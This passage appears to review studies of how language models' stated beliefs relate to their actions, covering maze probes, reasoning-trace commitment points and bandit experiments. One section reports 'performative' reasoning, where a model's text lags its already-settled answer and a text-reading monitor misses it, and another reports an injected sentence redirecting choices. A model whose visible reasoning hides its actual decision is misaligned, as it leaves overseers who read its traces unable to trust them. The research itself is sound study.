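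In the maze, the payoffs are the values that Okcu and colleagues fitted to the model's moves. The table shows the averages before and after reasoning for all decisions, for the 2,465 in which every probe was correct both times, and for the 762 in states that were not in the probes' training data. Entropy measures how widely the belief is spread.

| Decisions | R | I | Regret (R + I) | Entropy of the belief |
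|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.214 → 0.314 | 0.681 → 0.582 | 1.494 → 2.085 |
| Every probe correct | 0.514 → 0.288 | 0.163 → 0.266 | 0.676 → 0.554 | 1.106 → 1.811 |
| States new to the probes | 0.316 → 0.199 | 0.384 → 0.472 | 0.700 → 0.670 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

Across all decisions, the gap fell by 43% after reasoning, while beliefs became more diffuse and the value of perfect information rose. The researchers conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs sharper.

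### Whether the gap really shrank

A blurrier probe can produce the same pattern even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a player in the worked game always chooses A. A sharp probe reads a belief of 0.7 in half of the rounds and 0.1 in the other half. A blurry probe that cannot distinguish these rounds reads the average, 0.4, in all of them.

| Probe | R | I | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
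| Sharp (0.7 or 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| Blurry (always 0.4) | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With the sharp probe, A is a mistake that loses 1.9 points in half of the rounds. With the blurry probe, A is always the best response, so the gap disappears and all the regret counts as missing information. Total regret stays at 1.6 because it is a plain average over the belief, so blurring doesn't change it as long as the average belief stays the same.

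The maze results contain a natural example of this effect. Before reasoning, the gap was 0.467 over all decisions but only 0.316 in states left out of the probes' training. The value of perfect information was 0.214 over all decisions and 0.384 in the new states, and regret was nearly the same, at 0.681 and 0.700. There is no reason to expect the model to behave differently in the new states, since the probes' training does not affect it. The probes' predictions were less certain there, and this alone appears to have lowered the gap by 0.15, three-quarters of the fall attributed to reasoning.

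The states new to the probes give the fairer comparison, since entropy there rose only from 2.788 to 3.020. The gap still fell by 37%, so blurring probably doesn't account for all of the drop. But regret, which blurring shouldn't affect, fell by only 4%.

A second problem is that errors in the fitted values can count as a belief-action gap. Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the moves made without reasoning and another to the moves made after it, and these predicted only 29.2% and 45.2% of unseen moves, respectively. If the fitted values rank the moves badly, the model will often seem to choose a move it values less. Suppose, for example, that the belief is exact and the fitted values always put one move 1 point ahead of the other three. The average gap is then the share of moves that the values fail to predict, which would be 0.71 without reasoning and 0.55 after it. The gap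 would fall by 23% with no change in the model's beliefs.

A better fit could still reflect a real improvement if the model pursued its aims more consistently after reasoning. But the fitted values may simply describe one group of moves better than the other, and the measurements cannot distinguish these explanations. In the study, moves made without reasoning were much more unevenly divided among the four directions. A habit of moving right could be mistaken in the fit for a preference for cells further to the right.

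The two sets of values also have no common unit, but this is a smaller worry because shrinking every value after reasoning would lower both R and I, and I rose. Changing the assumed sharpness of the model's choices didn't reverse the result either, but that setting applied to both fits at once, so this check doesn't address the main problem.

The fitting method can work well. In a related maze with four rooms, when the experimenters kept the hidden states and the procedure but replaced the model's moves with moves along a shortest path, accuracy on unseen cases rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The low accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's own moves, which no simple set of values describes well. A firmer test would score both conditions by the number of steps left to the goal, a measure that is the same before and after reasoning and needs no fitting.

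### When the choice settles

Other measurements from the same maze don't depend on the fitted values. For 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning trace at up to 80 places, forced the model to name a move at each cut, and recorded the probabilities of the four directions. They defined commitment as the first cut after which the preferred move never changed.

The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. Before any reasoning, the forced choice favored moving right, but reasoning largely overcame this bias. The starting probability of the eventual move averaged 0.66 for right, 0.37 for left, and 0.14 each for up and down.

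The model's preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically 49% of the way through the reasoning trace. In the 753 decisions where the text reached an explicit conclusion, the forced choice had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. But commitment can be identified only in hindsight, because even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, the preferred move still changed later in about 9% of cases.

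To see whether corrected beliefs caused these changes in preferred move, the experimenters also stopped the trace at many points and asked the model six questions, four about the walls next to it and two about the key and the door. At least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of 682 changes (2.1%). Of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, 66 happened while all six answers stayed correct.

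This is weaker evidence against beliefs than it appears. The walls, key and door don't change while the model reasons, and the answers were already right about 83% of the time before commitment. Someone who looks at a printed maze and decides to go right instead of left has usually noticed something about the route, such as a dead end six cells away. The six questions could not detect such a discovery. Asking how many steps remain to the key after each possible move would be a better test, because a change in those answers should change the best move.

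The beliefs the model stated in its six answers helped to predict when it would switch from preferring a good move to preferring a worse one. This happened within three sentences at 6.6% of the points where the preferred move was good. A forecast based on the model's confidence and progress scored 0.273 on a standard measure for predicting rare events, on which random guessing would score 0.066. Adding the six answers raised the score to 0.334.

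In three further decisions, the model tried to walk into a wall. When asked separately, it correctly reported each time that the way was blocked. Not knowing the route cannot explain the mistake, since the model only needed to know about one neighbouring cell. But these three cases were chosen because they were failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Early commitment on exam questions

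Two other groups found that models settle on an answer well before they stop writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: with a probe trained on the hidden states, by forcing the model to answer early, and by asking another language model, the monitor, whether the text so far had reached an answer.

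On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two figures were closer for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227.

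Boppana and colleagues call text "performative" when it continues after the model has become confident but does not disclose that confidence. The monitor's delay is partly due to its instructions, which let it give no answer when the text was insufficient so that it would not solve the question itself. The early success of the forced answers is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model could often have answered correctly by its own standards with almost no reasoning.

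Traces also contained real changes of mind. In DeepSeek-R1's answers on the easier set, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about twice as common per step when the probe's confidence was 90% or lower at some point. In one question about Python, the probe's top answer suited Python 2, then changed when the trace mentioned that the question was about Python 3.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on an answer. They tested three models on mathematics, logic and science questions, forcing each model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recording the answer's probability. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this probability most. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

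| Model | Task | Definition of commitment | Position in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Maze | Last change of preferred move | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Exam questions | Largest rise in confidence | 43–68% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Exam questions | Largest rise in confidence | 13–23% |

The two studies of gpt-oss-20b place commitment at a similar point, but one describes it as gradual and the other as sudden. Averaging may explain some of this difference. If each trace jumped from doubt to confidence at a different point, the average curve would still rise smoothly. But a single jump per trace doesn't fit the six changes of preference per decision in the maze, so the task probably matters too.

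The studies also differ on how much question difficulty matters. Boppana and colleagues found it important in *Reasoning Theater*, while Scalena and colleagues found it less important than the model family. This could be because Scalena and colleagues discarded every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and *Reasoning Theater* found the earliest commitment on questions of that kind.

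To test how the text after the boundary affects the answer, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed only numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. They call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. But altering half of its numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model must still be using this text, even though it normally doesn't change the answer.

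Early commitment limits what a trace can show about the belief-action gap. If a model settles on a move halfway through and states its forecast of the opponent near the end, the forecast cannot have caused the move, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that the belief governs the choice. An experimenter could check this by recording the forecast and the preferred action at every cut in the trace, as in the maze, to see which changes first.

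### Changing the text and changing the hidden state

The maze experimenters also tested what could redirect a choice by combining the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had made a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, depending on where they cut the text, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the decision that supplied the prompt. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its preferred move in only 5.8% of cases.

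The effect was almost as strong with the first tenth of the other trace as with the first nine-tenths. This is surprising because, in its own maze position, the model gave the eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth. The way the pairs were selected may explain this, and the results from early cuts should be treated with more caution than those from late ones.

A single added sentence could also redirect the model by claiming that a second look at the grid showed the runner-up move to be correct. The model always switched to the runner-up when its probability for the eventual move was below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in 9.6% of cases.

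These experiments show that gpt-oss-20b follows what its trace contains, but they don't show that it follows a belief. The added sentence recommends a move. The transplanted reasoning describes a different position and may also discuss the move that suits it, so the model could be following either the description or the recommendation. An experiment could separate these by adding a sentence that falsely reports a wall on the right but recommends nothing. If the model then avoided moving right, a belief written in the trace would have guided its choice.

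Edits to the hidden state had much less effect. They targeted the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where a trained formula could estimate how decided the model was. Its estimates correlated at 0.77 with the actual sharpness of the preference, compared with 0.64 for predictions from length. Steering these tokens towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of the same size. Replacing the tokens' entire state at the best layer with the state from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

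Okcu and colleagues caution that these failures don't show that the model doesn't use the information. The comparison with text is also uneven. A transplanted trace can run to hundreds of tokens and passes through every layer, while the edit affects 12 tokens and leaves the earlier text available for the model to use again. The formula also measured how decided the model was rather than which move it preferred. Finally, the experimenters had no vector that could reliably change the move, so they did not show that the method can work in this model.

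### Knowing and doing with a row of buttons

In the maze, both the belief and the valuation were estimates. In a bandit problem, researchers can check a written calculation against a known rule. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several buttons. Each button's reward varies randomly around its own fixed average. Pressing the button with the best record earns more now, but pressing another may reveal a better one.

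Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, a Google model, to follow a standard solution, the upper confidence bound or UCB rule. It gives each button a score and chooses the highest. In the general form that *When Greedy Wins* (2025) gives,

score = average reward + C × √(log t / N)

where t is the number of presses so far, N is how often the player has pressed this button, and C sets how much weight exploration receives. A button with few presses gets a large bonus because its average is uncertain. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

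In one printed example, the model has pressed blue 4 times and green 7 times, and C is √2. Blue's rewards average 0.49, so its score is

0.49 + √(2 × ln 11 / 4) ≈ 0.49 + 1.09 = 1.58

Green's correct score is also about 1.6, and the untried buttons have infinite scores. The model wrote 1.17 for blue, 1.47 for green and infinity for the others. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green.

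To score "knowing", the experimenters accepted a calculation if the model's written scores and the correct ones ranked the same button highest, even if the calculation contained errors such as 1.17 for 1.58. To score "doing", they called a press optimal if it followed the rule, and greedy if it chose the highest-scoring button among those already tried when an untried one was better.

The model's calculations were correct in 87% of steps, or 89% according to another passage of the paper. For those steps, the main text reports 58% greedy presses and 21% optimal ones, while the introduction reports 64% greedy. These figures are roughly consistent if 58% and 21% are shares of all steps. In that case, the model followed a correct calculation with the optimal press only about a quarter of the time (21 out of 87).

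The 87% may overstate how much the model knew. By definition, every greedy press happened while some button was untried, when the correct calculation only requires noticing that an untried button has an infinite score. A model that never tries the last few buttons faces this same easy question at every step, and each time it is counted as knowing the right answer but failing to act on it. In the printed example, the model also made its error when comparing the scores. It wrongly called one button the highest and then pressed it.

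A greedy press can also be a reasonable response to a belief about the next reward. If green has given high rewards and an untried button is likely to be average, green has the higher expected reward on the next press. Trying another button is worthwhile only because the player has 50 presses and can use what it learns in later ones. The greedy presses show that the model failed to follow a rule it had written down, which is an example of the wider knowing-doing gap, but they don't establish a belief-action gap in the one-round sense.

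### Greed and repetition

Without the UCB instructions, Gemma2 models also explored too little. In problems with ten buttons, the 9B and 27B versions tried about 65% of the buttons when they could reason first, and the 2B version tried 40%. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With twenty buttons, the larger models reached 45%. They mostly stopped exploring after about ten presses because they settled on the best button they had found.

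The smallest model had another fault, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. They built records of random play and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The 2B model chose the repeated button 96% of the time, even when another had given higher rewards. The 27B model chose it only 14% of the time and was greedy instead. The researchers suggest that frequency bias comes from training on text, where continuing a pattern is often right.

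When the experimenters made the model try every button at the start, the 27B version came close to the results of the UCB rule. It could therefore choose well among buttons it had information about. Its main weakness was gathering that information, and improving the step from belief to action would not fix that.

### Training on the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote a short trace and named a button, and the program gave it a reward. Training raised the probability of traces and presses that led to higher rewards. The model lost 5 points if it failed to name a valid button, and another penalty kept it close to its original behaviour.

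After 30,000 updates, both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried fell at first but ended 12 percentage points higher than before training. When the record contained up to ten repetitions, the share of presses that copied the repeated button fell from 70% to 35%, but copying remained common in records with many repetitions.

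This kind of training depended heavily on the model writing out its reasoning. Without a reasoning trace, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained one with a trace. Doubling the token limit from 256 to 512 brought the trained 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. In noughts and crosses, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, training raised the 2B model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, but only to 0.45 when the prompt did not list the legal moves.

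The model did not need traces, however, when it could copy an expert. The team also trained the 2B model on about 1.6 million presses made by the UCB rule. One version learned the rule's calculations as well as its presses, and the other learned only the presses. Both performed about as well as the rule. A model can learn to choose well without writing down anything that resembles a belief, at least in problems this simple.

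Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they tested knowing and doing in the 27B model and report training results for the 2B and 9B models. The higher rewards and wider exploration after training could come from a narrower gap, but they could also come from better calculations or a stronger habit of trying new buttons. One variation gave the model an extra point for each untried button it chose during training, which raised its coverage from about 50% to 70%. Because the extra point changes what the training rewards, the model may have come to value untried buttons more without its choices following its beliefs more closely.

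### A plan before each task

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) later applied the test to a trained model. In *PaperGuide*, they trained small models to answer questions about scientific papers. Agents doing this task often repeat a fruitless search even after correctly working out that the answer must be in another section. The PaperGuide models first write a plan, then carry it out with search and reading tools.

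The model was first trained to imitate example runs by a larger model, each beginning with a summary of the plan. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the plan and the solution separately. The plan was rewarded only if the final answer was right, and the reward was larger if the model had given the plan's wording a high probability. A model trained with the full method made 31.3% fewer tool calls than one trained by conventional imitation, and was only slightly more accurate.

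The 7-billion-parameter version and its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then each played 64 three-button UCB problems of 50 steps.

| | Base model | PaperGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with correct reasoning | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Steps with correct reasoning and correct action | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Correct reasoning turned into correct action | 41.6% | 50.3% |

The last row suggests a narrower gap after training, but it covers only a small part of the play because both models reasoned incorrectly in more than four-fifths of the steps. Random guessing among three buttons would identify the best one a third of the time, about twice as often as either model did, so many of their responses may have contained no usable calculation.

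The 50.3% and 41.6% also come from different sets of steps, because each rate covers only the steps where that model reasoned correctly. If PaperGuide reasoned correctly mainly in easy situations, such as when one button was still untried, that might explain its higher rate. At face value, the share of steps with both correct reasoning and correct action rose by 2.6 percentage points, with about 1.2 points due to more frequent correct reasoning and about 1.4 to the higher rate of acting on it.

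PaperGuide had two stages of training that the base model did not, imitation and reinforcement learning, so comparing the two models doesn't show which stage helped. Testing a version trained only by imitation would isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning. To isolate the step from reasoning to action, the experimenters could give every version the same prompts with a correct table of scores already filled in, asking it only to choose a button. No version could then do better by calculating more often or more accurately.
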